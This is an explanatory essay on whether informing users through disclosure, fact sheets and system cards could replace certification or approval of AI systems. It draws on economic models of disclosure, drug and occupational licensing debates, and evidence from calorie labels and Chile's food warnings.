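# Can informing users replace central certification of AI safety?

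## What do disclosure, certification and approval each do?

Governments have several ways to deal with products that can hurt people. They can make the seller tell buyers about the danger, rely on an expert body to test the product and vouch for it, or keep the product off the market until an expert body has approved it. Food, medicines, loans and cars all fall under some mix of these.

Companies offer artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer medical questions, write software and screen job applicants. Many of these systems reach American customers without any standardised evaluation beforehand, as the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, has pointed out. Some people want an approval body for AI modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs may go on sale. Others answer that such a body is unnecessary because adults can decide for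 themselves once they are well informed about the risks. Who is right depends a good deal on which risk is involved and who gets the information.

### One pill under three sets of rules

Disclosure means giving people information about a product and letting them choose. The law may require disclosure, but nobody passes judgment on the product. Certification is a judgment by an expert body that a product meets a standard, and a maker may still sell the product without certification. Approval, which many writers call licensing, is certification that the law requires before release.

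Melatonin, a hormone that people take to help them sleep, can be subject to disclosure, certification or approval, depending on the country and the product. The medical review *Melatonin* says that the FDA classes it only as a nutritional supplement in the United States. Anyone there can read the label and decide whether to take it, which is an example of disclosure.

Some American supplements also carry a certification seal. The US Pharmacopeia (USP) sets standards that medicine makers must meet by law and supplement makers may adopt voluntarily. Its *Dietary Supplement Verification Program* covers melatonin. To carry the seal, a maker must let USP audit the factory, review its quality-control paperwork and test the product in a laboratory. Switzerland and the United Kingdom require approval instead. Melatonin counts as a medicine there, so it needs a marketing licence, which a regulator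 can refuse. People can get it only on prescription, which adds a doctor's judgment to the regulator's.

| | What the buyer gets | Who can stop a sale | Melatonin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Facts | The buyer | Label on a US supplement |
| Certification | An expert verdict, to heed or ignore | The buyer | USP seal on the same bottle |
| Approval | Only products that passed | The approving body, then the buyer | UK marketing licence |

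A label informs buyers only if it is accurate, and melatonin labels are often wrong. The review cites a survey in which supplements contained between 17% and 478% of the melatonin stated on the label, and about a quarter also contained serotonin, another hormone. *Validated UHPLC Methods for Melatonin Quantification Reveal Regulatory Violations* reports European tests in 2025 that found the same problem in products from ordinary drug stores and registered pharmacies. One tablet labelled 0.295 mg contained 0.11 mg, and another labelled 0.1 mg contained 0.18 mg.

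The seal addresses this. It covers what is in the pill and how the factory made it, but not whether melatonin helps anyone sleep, because a certificate covers only what its standard does. Drug approval requires more. The FDA considers safety and efficacy together, because a more effective drug may justify a worse side effect, and the manufacturer must show before sale that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Now Institute argues that without this proof before sale, the public and enforcement agencies have to find the harm after it has happened.

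These words don't have fixed meanings in the literature. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, made the same distinction for occupations. In most American states of the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a test could put "CPA" after their names (certification), whereas nobody could practise medicine without a licence. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economic research, use "disclosure" more broadly, to include hospital rankings and *Consumer Reports* ratings. They point out that in all such schemes, information has no direct effect on who may sell, so bad sellers leave the market only if enough buyers avoid them.

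### How a free choice can go wrong

Leaving the decision to the buyer makes sense if the buyer knows what is on offer, weighs it sensibly and bears the consequences, but any of these conditions can fail.

Information asymmetry occurs when a seller knows more about a product's quality or danger than the buyer does. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how much damage this can do, using the example of used cars. In the example, the quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values the same car at 1.5*x*, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't see *x*. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is therefore worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, who won't pay *p* for it. Cutting the price removes the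 best of the remaining cars, and the average car is still worth only three-quarters of the new price to a buyer, so no car sells at any price. If both sides had the same information, and buyers had the money, all the cars would sell, for an average gain of half a unit of value per car.

Disclosure is the obvious remedy, provided the information is true and reaches the buyer. Akerlof lists others, including guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and licensing. The problem doesn't by itself justify requiring approval. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that "lemons" markets are a general phenomenon where buyers know less than sellers, and that a minimum quality standard may or may not make society better off.

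Misjudgment, where the buyer has the facts but still makes the wrong decision, is a harder problem. The buyer might misread a probability, or trust a fluent answer over the warning printed beneath it. More facts can make this worse. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find the flood of mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. Disclosure might still reduce misjudgment through short, well-timed warnings, and a certification seal can reduce it by leaving the buyer less to judge.

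People disagree about whether it is a failure when an informed buyer chooses badly. Friedman thought it was not. He argued that if buyers are too ignorant to tell good practitioners from bad, the remedy is to give them the relevant information, which certification does. Anyone who then goes to an uncertified practitioner "in full knowledge" has no grounds for complaint, in his view. Someone who thinks people predictably misjudge certain risks, even when well informed, will want more than certification.

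The remaining problem is harm to third parties. Such harm is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the choice that caused it. Friedman opposed medical licensing, but he accepted that externalities were an argument for it that a believer in free markets had to take seriously. His example was an incompetent physician who sets off an epidemic. He considered bad treatment that hurts only the patient a matter between patient and physician, but an epidemic also hurts people the physician never treated.

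Disclosure, such as a leaflet given to a patient, can protect other people only if the user cares enough about them to act on it. Some users do, but those who weigh only their own share of the harm will take risks that leave people worse off overall. Voluntary certification has much the same weakness, since few buyers will pay extra for a seal that protects strangers. Approval can in principle prevent this kind of harm, but only if the approving body tests for harm to bystanders as well as to customers.

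Disclosure could in principle fix a lack of information, and it could reduce misjudgment somewhat. It can do little about harm to others unless they also get the information and have some way to protect themselves.

### Telling users and telling everyone else

People often use the word "transparency" without specifying who the information is for. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people (ordinary users, people who build AI products, and policymakers) about 13 transparency features, and sorted the features into two groups. The first group contains features users may see while using the system, such as source citations, confidence indicators and notes on what the system should not be used for. The second concerns how the system is governed, and includes independent audits, benchmark results, information about training data and public documentation.

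The system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and known risks, is one of the governance features. Only 29% of the end-users in the survey knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. The exact figures are unreliable because the sample was small, with just 56 policymakers, most of whom the researchers reached through personal networks, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain.

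A company can publish a long and honest system card and still leave nearly all of its users no better informed. But a journalist, an insurer or an independent researcher may read the card and act on it for others, and one such reader can matter more than thousands of users who skim it. The claim that informed users make approval unnecessary might be true because users themselves choose well, or because experts read the documents and put pressure on developers, and these two explanations need separate evidence.

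The audiences also need different information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advises the state's policymakers on the most capable general-purpose models, describes commitments that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These call for public transparency, with further detail for trusted actors such as the developer's home government. That split makes sense for some hazards, because a regulator may need to know precisely how a model could help an attacker, but giving every user the same details would be unwise. The report also notes that foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products, may power an application without its users knowing, in which case those users can't act on a warning about the model.

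If officials can read a confidential safety report but can't hold back the release, the arrangement is still disclosure, though to a more expert reader. It becomes approval when the release requires their permission.

### What "substitute" means

Disclosure is a substitute for approval if it provides at least as much safety without an approval step. That safety has to cover everyone the product affects, including people who don't use it. Disclosure should also be compared with approval as it would work in practice, where the approving body sometimes passes a dangerous product and sometimes delays a useful one.

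The claim that disclosure can fully replace approval is a strong one, and two weaker claims are often mistaken for it. The first is that disclosure is useful alongside approval, which is hard to dispute, since approved medicines come with leaflets. The second is that disclosure gives up some safety but is worth it because people keep their freedom or get good products sooner. Many sensible people believe this, but it is a view about how much safety is worth, and anyone who holds it accepts that disclosure is not a full substitute.

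Medicine also shows that disclosure can depend heavily on approval. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of the US agency's study of AI accountability, treats the side effects on a drug's label as "residual risk", the danger that remains after testing and review. Much of the information on a label is known only because the regulator required clinical trials. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that drugs were once about as opaque as AI systems are today, and that the FDA's demands pushed companies to produce knowledge that the whole sector then used. Anyone who proposes disclosure without approval has to explain what else would make developers run the tests.

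Dranove and Jin hold that disclosure both complements and substitutes for other ways of assuring quality. Sometimes it leads to regulation. In their example, a 2000 US law made cars' rollover risk public, which helped bring about minimum performance standards in 2005.

Disclosure might be enough for some AI risks and inadequate for others. US rules for medical devices make a similar distinction, sorting devices into three classes by risk, according to NTIA. Most devices in the lowest class can be sold without prior review, most in the middle class require the maker to notify the FDA before sale, and most in the highest class need approval.

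### Two tests

Two questions help to tell these cases apart. Does disclosure change behaviour? And does the person informed bear the risk?

Disclosure has to change somebody's behaviour. A user might stop relying on a bad answer, or a developer might fix the product before the bad news gets out, which is known as reformulation. Shen and colleagues describe an "impact gap" between the information that companies disclose and any real change in what developers do or the public understands. They distinguish this gap from two earlier failures, in which the rule asks for the wrong facts or nobody makes sure that the facts are right, so a rule can avoid both failures and still have no effect.

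Who bears the risk matters especially for AI because, as the AI Now Institute stresses, the "user" is often an organisation that applies the system to other people. An employer who buys software to screen job applicants may get excellent documentation, but the applicants it rejects get none of it. Even applicants who are told about the software usually can't opt out, and information helps people at risk only if they can use it to make a choice.

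When someone asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor, the person who sees the warning is mostly the person who will suffer if the answer is wrong, so disclosure at least reaches the right reader. It is less clear whether the warning changes what the reader does. When Smith and colleagues gave end-users a low-stakes task, 12% ranked limits on what the system should be used for among the three most useful features. For a health query, 44% did. More people evidently want to know the limits when their health is at stake, but the survey doesn't show that they would then call the doctor. The harm also isn't purely private, because if the rash is measles and the chatbot is reassuring, other people could catch it, as in Friedman's epidemic example.

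Suppose a model can find weaknesses in computer networks and help someone break in, and the developer discloses this so clearly that every user understands it. Honest users learn little that bears on their own safety, and criminals learn that the tool works. If a criminal uses it to lock a hospital out of its records, the warning to users doesn't help the hospital, which never used the model or agreed to its terms. Warning the hospital's security staff or the makers of its software might help, since they can repair the weakness, but they would have to hear about it and finish the repair before the attack.

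## Why might informed users need no approval body?

Most of the people who have argued that informed adults don't need an approval body were writing about doctors and medicines. The economist Milton Friedman wanted states to stop licensing physicians. Two later economists, Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok, want to end the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market, and the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that patients have a right to buy unapproved drugs. For AI, Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has proposed a short fact sheet for users, though he claims much less for it than the others do for their proposals.

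Friedman and Flanigan would let experts go on certifying products to inform buyers, and Klein and Tabarrok expect private testers and a voluntary FDA to do the certifying. They object to the power to stop a sale to an adult who has seen the verdict and wants the product anyway. Some of their reasons hold up better for AI than others.

### Whose judgment of the risk?

Flanigan's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017) starts from informed consent, the rule that a doctor may not treat a competent adult who refuses, even if refusing means death. It gives three reasons for the rule. Patients who can refuse treatment trust their doctors more and are safer from abuse, which is usually good for their health. They know better than a doctor how a treatment fits the rest of their lives. And they have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, even if they decide badly.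 She thinks these reasons apply as much to taking a drug as to refusing one.

Flanigan's argument about values carries over most easily to AI. To approve a drug, officials must decide whether its benefits justify its side effects, and Flanigan argues that this is a value judgment, on which medical experts have no special authority. Suppose a painkiller works well but kills one user in 5,000. A person in constant agony may accept that risk, while a person with a stiff back probably won't, and both can be right. If the FDA refuses the drug, it imposes the second person's choice on the first. Similarly, a chatbot that sometimes invents court cases can be useful to a lawyer who checks every citation but dangerous for someone who goes to court without a lawyer.

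Flanigan's scheme would change little for cautious people. Officials would still certify drugs, insurers could refuse to pay for uncertified ones, and anyone unsure could ask a doctor. Although drugs would no longer need approval, pharmacists could keep some dangerous ones behind the counter to check that the buyer is competent to decide. The same system could track deadly drugs and drugs that people could use in crimes.

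The bioethicist Craig Klugman replied to Flanigan in *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (Cato Unbound, 2017). He doubts that patients can learn enough to choose well, and he objects that some drugs harm other people as well as the user. Careless use of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took the drug. Certification partly addresses his worry about knowledge, but not his worry about harm to others. Flanigan's defence of what she calls self-regarding choices doesn't give anyone a right to risk a stranger's health.

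### Delay and blame

An approval body delays good products as well as bad ones because it can't tell them apart until it has finished its review. Suppose 100 products each wait a year for review, and the review catches the five that are dangerous. If each of the other 95 would have brought one unit of benefit in that year, the wait loses 95 units of benefit. The review is then worthwhile only if the dangerous products would have done more than 19 units of harm each, which could easily be true of only some kinds of product. This calculation also leaves out products that nobody develops because review would cost too much.

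Flanigan adds that people who take an unapproved drug have accepted its risks, while people who die waiting for a drug never agreed to wait.

Delay may be worse for AI than for drugs in one respect, because developers replace their leading models within months and a year-long review could end after the model had already been replaced. But users waiting for a new model can usually do much of the same work with the previous one, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has no existing drug to use in the meantime.

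*Free to Choose* (1980), by the economists Milton and Rose Friedman, makes the complaint about blame by asking readers to imagine being the official who decides on a new drug. If the official approves a drug that turns out to kill people, the official's name will be on every front page. If the official refuses a drug that would have saved people, hardly anyone will notice, because those people are dead and their families don't know that the drug could have helped. An official who wants to avoid disgrace will therefore refuse or postpone too many good drugs.

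Klein and Tabarrok make the same argument in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, with a story from Henry Miller, a former FDA official. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

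The incentive is plausible, but apart from a statistical study of drug approvals that both works rely on, much of their evidence is anecdotal, and some of it counts against their argument. Klein and Tabarrok say that AIDS patients, who organised and protested, did make officials answer for delay. They also credit reforms in the 1990s with speeding up approvals without raising the rate at which companies later withdrew drugs. The Friedmans told people who wanted to reform the FDA rather than abolish it that they might as well ask for a cat that barks, which is hard to reconcile with the results Klein and Tabarrok report.

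Klein and Tabarrok also argue that bad approvals tend to get corrected because injured people complain and sue, whereas nobody complains about a drug they have never heard of. The argument is good if people can trace the harm to the product and the harm is small enough to learn from. A chatbot that gives wrong doses of common medicines may meet both conditions, but an AI system that helps someone start an epidemic may meet neither.

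### Who gains from the rules?

Friedman also distrusted approval for a political reason. Barbers care far more than their customers do about the rules for barbers, so barbers end up writing the rules. Friedman cites a finding that three-quarters of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of people who already held a licence. He thought such boards kept out competitors without improving the work. The American Medical Association, for example, urged states to let only citizens practise medicine. Many physicians fled Germany and Austria after Hitler came to power in 1933, yet the United States admitted the same number of foreign-trained physicians to practice in the five years after as in the five years before.

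High standards can also lower the average quality of care if they leave some patients with no doctor, because the average includes those patients. Friedman describes a meeting about entry to the legal profession where a colleague asked whether car makers should sell nothing below the standard of a Cadillac. A member of the audience replied that the country did need every lawyer to meet that standard.

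Friedman expected certification to do much less damage than licensing, since customers can go to uncertified accountants if the certified ones charge too much. He also described a milder rule, registration, which only requires people to put their names on a list. A numbered taxi, for instance, helps a robbed passenger find the driver. But he predicted that each trade would push registration towards certification and certification towards licensing. This is a problem for his compromise, because a voluntary seal for AI might become mandatory.

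*Free to Choose* gives the example of trucking. In 1935 the American railways, which were losing business to trucks, got Congress to put trucking firms under the commission that regulated railways. About 89,000 firms applied for certificates and the commission granted about 27,000. The number of licensed firms then fell from over 25,000 in 1939 to 14,648 in 1974, while the freight they carried between cities grew 27-fold. The comparison with AI is limited because these were certificates of "public convenience and necessity", so a rival could object that the public didn't need another trucking firm. A body that tested only for safety couldn't refuse a company on that ground, though established companies might still lobby for tests that suited them.

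Large firms can also gain from rules that nobody designed for their benefit. Some of the cost of preparing a safety file is the same for a company of any size. If that fixed cost is $2 million, a startup with $10 million in revenue spends 20% of its revenue on the file, while a company with $100 billion in revenue spends 0.002%.

Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, makes this argument about disclosure rules. Lawmakers have proposed that AI developers publish such things as impact assessments, the results of attempts to make a model misbehave, and details of training data. Perault argues that these rules would burden startups far more than big platforms with thousands of lawyers, and that many of them would breach the constitutional protection of free speech. As an alternative, he suggests that the developers of base models, also called foundation models, publish a brief fact sheet. It could contain:

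- the date at which the model's training data ends
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service and, where relevant, to content standards and privacy policies
- results on objective, standardised benchmarks, if these are uncontroversial and cheap enough for a startup to produce

Developers would issue a sheet with each new model and update it if they learned of an important change. Startups that adapt someone else's model would not have to issue a sheet, because they may not know how the original developer trained the model. Any company could publish more, and Perault hopes that companies will compete to do so.

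Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if the rules for startups stay light. Perault offers the sheet in place of heavier disclosure rules and doesn't claim that it would make an approval body unnecessary. That claim would be hard to defend, because the sheet gives users little information about safety. They could see from the training date that they shouldn't rely on the model for last month's news, and they might be able to use the benchmarks to see which model writes better code. But unless a standard benchmark happens to measure these risks, they couldn't learn from the sheet how often the model gives dangerous medical advice or how much it could help an attacker. Replacing approval with disclosure would require a longer sheet, which would bring back the costs that Perault wants to spare startups.

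### Who would do the testing?

Klein and Tabarrok ask readers to imagine a Federal Electronics Administration that could forbid any appliance it hasn't tested. They expect most people to find the idea crazy, since a private organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories, already tests electrical goods. Manufacturers can sell goods without its mark, but shops prefer those that have it.

*The Sensible Alternative* argues that drugs could work in the same way. Health insurers pay for their members' treatment, so they have a reason to avoid drugs that make members sicker. A pharmacy that sells a harmful drug loses customers, and injured patients can sue. Klein and Tabarrok think more private testers would appear if the FDA lost its veto, because at present nobody gains much by studying a drug that no company plans to submit to the FDA. *Where Is the Market Failure Argument for the Interventions We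 Have?* points out that patients already need a doctor's approval to get prescription drugs. So FDA approval adds something only if doctors systematically prescribe badly and FDA approval corrects their mistakes.

Not all economists who want looser rules would go this far. In *Quotations*, a collection on the same website, Gary Becker suggests that if the FDA relaxed the requirement to prove that a drug works, it could let labels list the claims that clinical evidence supports separately from those it doesn't.

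The argument about doctors applies quite well to a hospital that buys an AI system for reading X-rays, since the hospital employs people who can judge the system. The argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone.

Somebody also has to pay for private tests. Friedman noted that a tester who sells a report to one customer can't stop that customer from passing it on. Private firms may therefore do less testing than people would be willing to pay for, and he accepted this as a possible reason for government certification. Charging the product's seller solves this problem but gives the tester a reason to be lenient. One of Klein and Tabarrok's examples of an organisation that vouches for quality is Moody's, which rates bonds and usually charges the issuer. Moody's gave its top rating to many mortgage securities that went bad in 2007 and 2008.

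### Would sellers reveal their faults unprompted?

In theory, sellers may disclose their quality even when no law requires it. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each showed that if buyers take silence as a sign of low quality, nearly every seller will want to disclose. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose there are ten products, one at each grade from 1 to 10. Each seller knows its product's grade and can prove it for free, but can't lie about it. Buyers pay a price equal to the grade they expect. If no seller proves its grade, buyers pay the average, 5.5, for any product. The sellers of products 6 to 10 would earn more by proving their grades, so they do. Buyers then know that a product without a proven grade must be between 1 and 5, and they will pay only 3 for it. The sellers of products 4 and 5 now do better by proving their grades too, and this continues until only the product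 graded 1 is left unproven.

| Grades still silent | Price of a silent product | Who gains by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Eventually only the seller of the worst product discloses nothing, and buyers can tell from this that its product is the worst. Unlike in Akerlof's used-car market, where good cars disappear because their owners can't prove their quality, sellers here can prove it. Buyers therefore end up as well informed as if the law had required disclosure.

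This works only if proof is truthful and cheap. If proving a grade costs the equivalent of two grade points, the sellers of products 8, 9 and 10 still gain by doing it, followed by the sellers of 7 and then 6. The process stops there, and the sellers of the five worst products stay silent and get 3 for each.

Buyers also have to notice when a seller doesn't disclose a product's quality. If they still assume the product is average, they pay 5.5 for it. The quality of products 1 to 5 then stays hidden, and buyers overpay for them by 2.5 points on average.

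Buyers must also know what scale products are graded on, and that the seller knows its own product's grade. These conditions are hard to meet for AI. A developer that has never tested whether its model helps people make weapons has no grade to hide, and if buyers can't tell an untested model from a bad one, the developer may even be better off not testing. With hundreds of benchmarks to choose from, a company can publish only the results that make its model look good, and few customers could name the ones it left out. Sellers also won't volunteer information about qualities that buyers don't pay for, such as how little a model helps criminals.

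Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people do read silence as bad news. One player saw a secret number and could either show it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, while the players holding the numbers earned more for high guesses, much as a seller gains when buyers think well of a product. The holders showed good numbers and hid bad ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on how they were doing. The holders' beliefs about the guesses were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they hid.

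Choosing an AI product is harder than the guessers' task, because they had only one number to think about and knew that someone was withholding it. Users get plenty of feedback on everyday errors, such as a wrong football score, but almost none on a failure that happens once in a million conversations. The experiment is therefore a reason to require companies to disclose rare dangers rather than trust them to do so voluntarily.

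### From a fact sheet to a safer choice

Mandatory disclosure works only if people use the information. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) describe the steps this requires. Users have to notice the information, understand it and act on it. Producers then have to notice the change in users' behavior and improve the product in response.

Suppose 1,000 people use a health chatbot, and its developer publishes a warning that it often overlooks dangerous combinations of medicines. If 400 users notice the warning, 200 of them understand it and 50 of those start checking with a pharmacist, then only 5% of users have changed their behaviour.

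The figures are invented, but real losses would multiply in the same way. If a bigger warning doubled the share of users who notice it, the result would rise to 10%. If everyone who understood the warning acted on it, the result would be 20%, so in this case making it easier to act could help more, perhaps with a button that sends the question to a pharmacist. Even if 90% of people got through each step, 27% of users would carry on as before. An approval body that catches the fault before release doesn't depend on any of these steps.

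Five per cent may still be enough if the developer responds. If those 50 people leave for a rival, the developer may fix the chatbot to avoid losing more users. That would make all the remaining users safer, including those who never saw the warning. But if the 50 keep using the chatbot and just double-check its answers, the developer loses no sales and has much less reason to change anything. Advice to double-check is common in AI warnings. It can make careful users safer without improving the product for everyone else.

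### Why a regulator might ban instead of warning

In *The "Would Have Banned" Label*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes replacing many product bans with disclosure. He notes that most of the products regulators ban have few apparent effects on third parties. For these products, he suggests, regulators should only be able to attach a label saying that they would have banned the product. People who trust the regulator could avoid labeled products, and everyone else could buy them. Rational consumers would be no worse off than under a ban, and often better off, even if the regulator were wise and honest.

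Hanson argues in *Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk* (2003) that people may have good reason to disbelieve a warning label. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making and that the listener can't check. If a regulator wants people to use a product a little less than they would choose to, it has a motive to exaggerate the danger. People know this and discount what it says. The regulator can then get only a crude message across, such as "good" or "bad", even when it knows the product's quality exactly.

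A much simpler version of Hanson's model shows how this leads to bans. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. People who knew the quality would want to use the product that many times a week, so six times for a quality of 6. The regulator would always prefer that they use it one time fewer. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between actual use and the use it prefers, so one large gap is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

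If the regulator can only label products, the most detailed scheme that people can believe has two grades. "Bad" means a quality below 7, and people who see that label use the product 3.5 times a week, the middle of the range. "Good" means a quality from 7 to 10, and people who see that label use the product 8.5 times a week. At quality 7 the regulator wants six uses a week, which is halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, so it gains nothing by mislabelling a product above or below 7.

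If the regulator can also ban products, it bans too many. It wants a product of quality 2 to get one use a week, and a ban (no uses) comes closer to that than the label "bad" (3.5 uses). The same reasoning leads it to ban everything below 2.75. But people then realise that anything still on sale must be better than 2.75, so they use a product labelled "bad" nearly five times a week. That is more than the regulator wants for products only slightly better than the banned ones, so it bans those too. People then become more confident in what is left, and the cycle repeats until the regulator bans everything below 4.4. If people could see quality for themselves, it would ban only products below 2.

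Bryan Caplan, another economist, makes the same point in *Robin, Radon, and Regulation*. If even a regulator obsessed with safety leaves something on the market, people conclude that it can't be very bad. Wickelgren (2023) finds a similar effect in a model of online services that intrude on privacy. Some consumers use a service without finding out how harmful it is, because they believe the regulator would have banned a very harmful one. If they thought a ban unlikely, they might look into it themselves. The power to ban can therefore make people less interested in disclosures. AI users might make the same inference even where no official checks models before release, and so be less careful without good reason.

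Official warnings can affect demand. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018), in *Market Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, found that changes to drug safety labels cut total demand by 16.9% within two years. That is a large response to a warning that leaves the drug on sale, but most of these drugs are chosen by doctors, who know how to read such labels. People who see a notice under a chatbot's answer would probably respond less.

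For supporters of disclosure, Hanson's model is a reason to publish evidence rather than verdicts. The regulator in the model can't prove its claims, unlike the sellers in the unraveling example, who can prove their grades. Test results that outsiders can repeat are much harder to dismiss than a label from an agency known for caution. Competing certifiers could also help. *A Model of Paternalism* explains that the closer an adviser's interests are to those of its audience, the finer the distinctions it can credibly make. A user who doesn't mind risk could therefore follow a certifier with the same attitude.

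The model shows how warnings can fail even when everyone is rational, so supporters of approval don't have to argue that the public is stupid. But it doesn't show that bans leave people better off. In the toy version, the average squared distance between users' choices and what they would have chosen with full information rises from 3.1 to 3.8 when the regulator has the power to ban. The average squared distance between users' choices and what the regulator wants falls from 4.1 to 2.8.

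Hanson proves a stronger result for regulators who want people to use more of a product than they would choose. On average, both the regulator and the public are better off if the regulator can't ban anything. This applies to a regulator who thinks people take too few medicines, or to a government that wants schools and hospitals to adopt AI faster.

The case for a ban depends on why the regulator wants less use. If the regulator is simply more timid than the public, a ban overrides people's own values, as Flanigan complains. The case is much stronger if the regulator is counting harm to strangers, such as a hospital that a criminal locks out of its records.

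## What have food labels changed?

Food labels are among the best tests of disclosure because researchers have tried them in real restaurants and tracked what people bought before and after labelling laws took effect. A label can change which food people choose. It can also lead producers to reformulate the food, which helps even people who never read the label.

### How much do shoppers respond?

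*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Eighteen were randomised trials, and most of the other seven compared people's choices before and after labels appeared. Thirteen of the 25 took place in restaurants or cafeterias, three in supermarkets and nine in laboratories, some of which imitated a shop or a canteen.

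The studies involved different meals, so the reviewers measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's meals vary. Labels cut the energy that people selected by 0.06 standard deviations. For an average meal of 600 calories with a standard deviation of 185, that is 11 calories, or 1.8%, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 calories. The reviewers rated this evidence as high-certainty, so they are confident that the effect is real but small. Someone who eats one such meal a day would cut about 4,000 calories a year, roughly two days' food, if they didn't make up for it at other meals.

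The effect on what people ate may be larger, at 35 calories, or 5.9%, but the reviewers gave that evidence a low rating. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a summary for general readers, explains that most of these were short laboratory studies and that some lacked enough detail about their methods.

An older review, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019), had more favorable results. It pooled 60 studies from 11 countries and found that labels cut energy intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%. People also ate 13.5% more vegetables, though only five studies measured that. World Obesity's summary of the research, *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, reports that labels made no significant difference to intake of sodium, saturated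 fat or fruit.

Cochrane's 1.8% is for what people picked or bought. Its figure for what they ate, 5.9%, is close to the older review's 6.6%, so the two reviews disagree less than they appear to. The older review also covered many kinds of food label, not just calorie counts, and mixed different study designs. Shangguan and colleagues searched for its studies in 2014, whereas the Cochrane search ran to August 2021. For a calorie count on a menu, 1.8% is the safer figure because it comes from randomised studies and hardly changes when only studies in which people paid for the food are counted.

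### Why would a producer change the recipe?

Shangguan and colleagues found that labels had much bigger effects on products than on shoppers. After labelling, products contained 64.3% less artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, and 8.9% less sodium. Both estimates are imprecise because the trans-fat figure rests on only three studies and the sodium figure on four. The fall in trans fat could plausibly be anywhere from 37.5% to 91.1%, and the fall in sodium could be close to zero.

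A label could change recipes more than it changes diets. As with the health chatbot, losing a few customers can be reason enough to improve a product, if the improvement costs less than the lost sales. Suppose a company sells a million packets of biscuits a year and makes 50 cents on each. If a warning label drives away 4% of its buyers, it loses $20,000 a year. If a recipe that avoids the warning costs $15,000 a year, the company will switch, and the other 96% of buyers will get a healthier biscuit without having noticed anything. If the new recipe costs $100,000 a year, the company will keep the old one, and the label will have helped only the 4% who left.

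A company may also act before it loses any sales, because it expects to lose them or doesn't want to look worse than a rival. Trials of calorie labels mostly miss these responses. A restaurant that takes part in a trial for a few weeks has little reason to redesign its menu, and the Cochrane reviewers say they did not assess how industry responds. Their 1.8% is therefore a fair estimate of how shoppers respond, but it may leave out most of the effect of a national labelling law.

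### Chile's black octagons

In June 2016 Chile began to require black octagonal warnings on the front of packaged food that is high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat, with one octagon for each. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. The same limits applied to cereal, cookies and every other processed solid food. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019, and companies knew from the start that it would.

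In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied breakfast cereal using the purchases of 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Sales of cereals with a warning label fell by 26.4% relative to cereals without one. Part of that gap comes from higher sales of the unlabelled cereals, so sales of the labelled ones fell by less than 26.4%.

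The researchers suspected that the warnings worked by correcting mistaken beliefs. To check, they asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels, to guess what was in each cereal. The correlation between guesses and facts was 0.76 for sugar but only 0.26 for calories, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sales of labelled cereals that people had thought were low in calories fell by around 40% relative to unlabelled ones, and the drop lasted. Sales of cereals that people already thought were high in calories also fell at first, but the effect faded within six months. By the same logic, a notice that chatbots make mistakes will do little for users who already know it.

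Producers responded too. In 2016, 55 cereals were over the calorie limit. By 2018, 13 of them had dropped below it, eight to almost exactly 350 calories. Of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit, nine had dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. This clustering just below the limits, which economists call bunching, is good evidence that companies were reacting to the rule, because a general trend toward healthier cereal would not explain it. Average sugar content, weighted by sales, fell by 11.5%.

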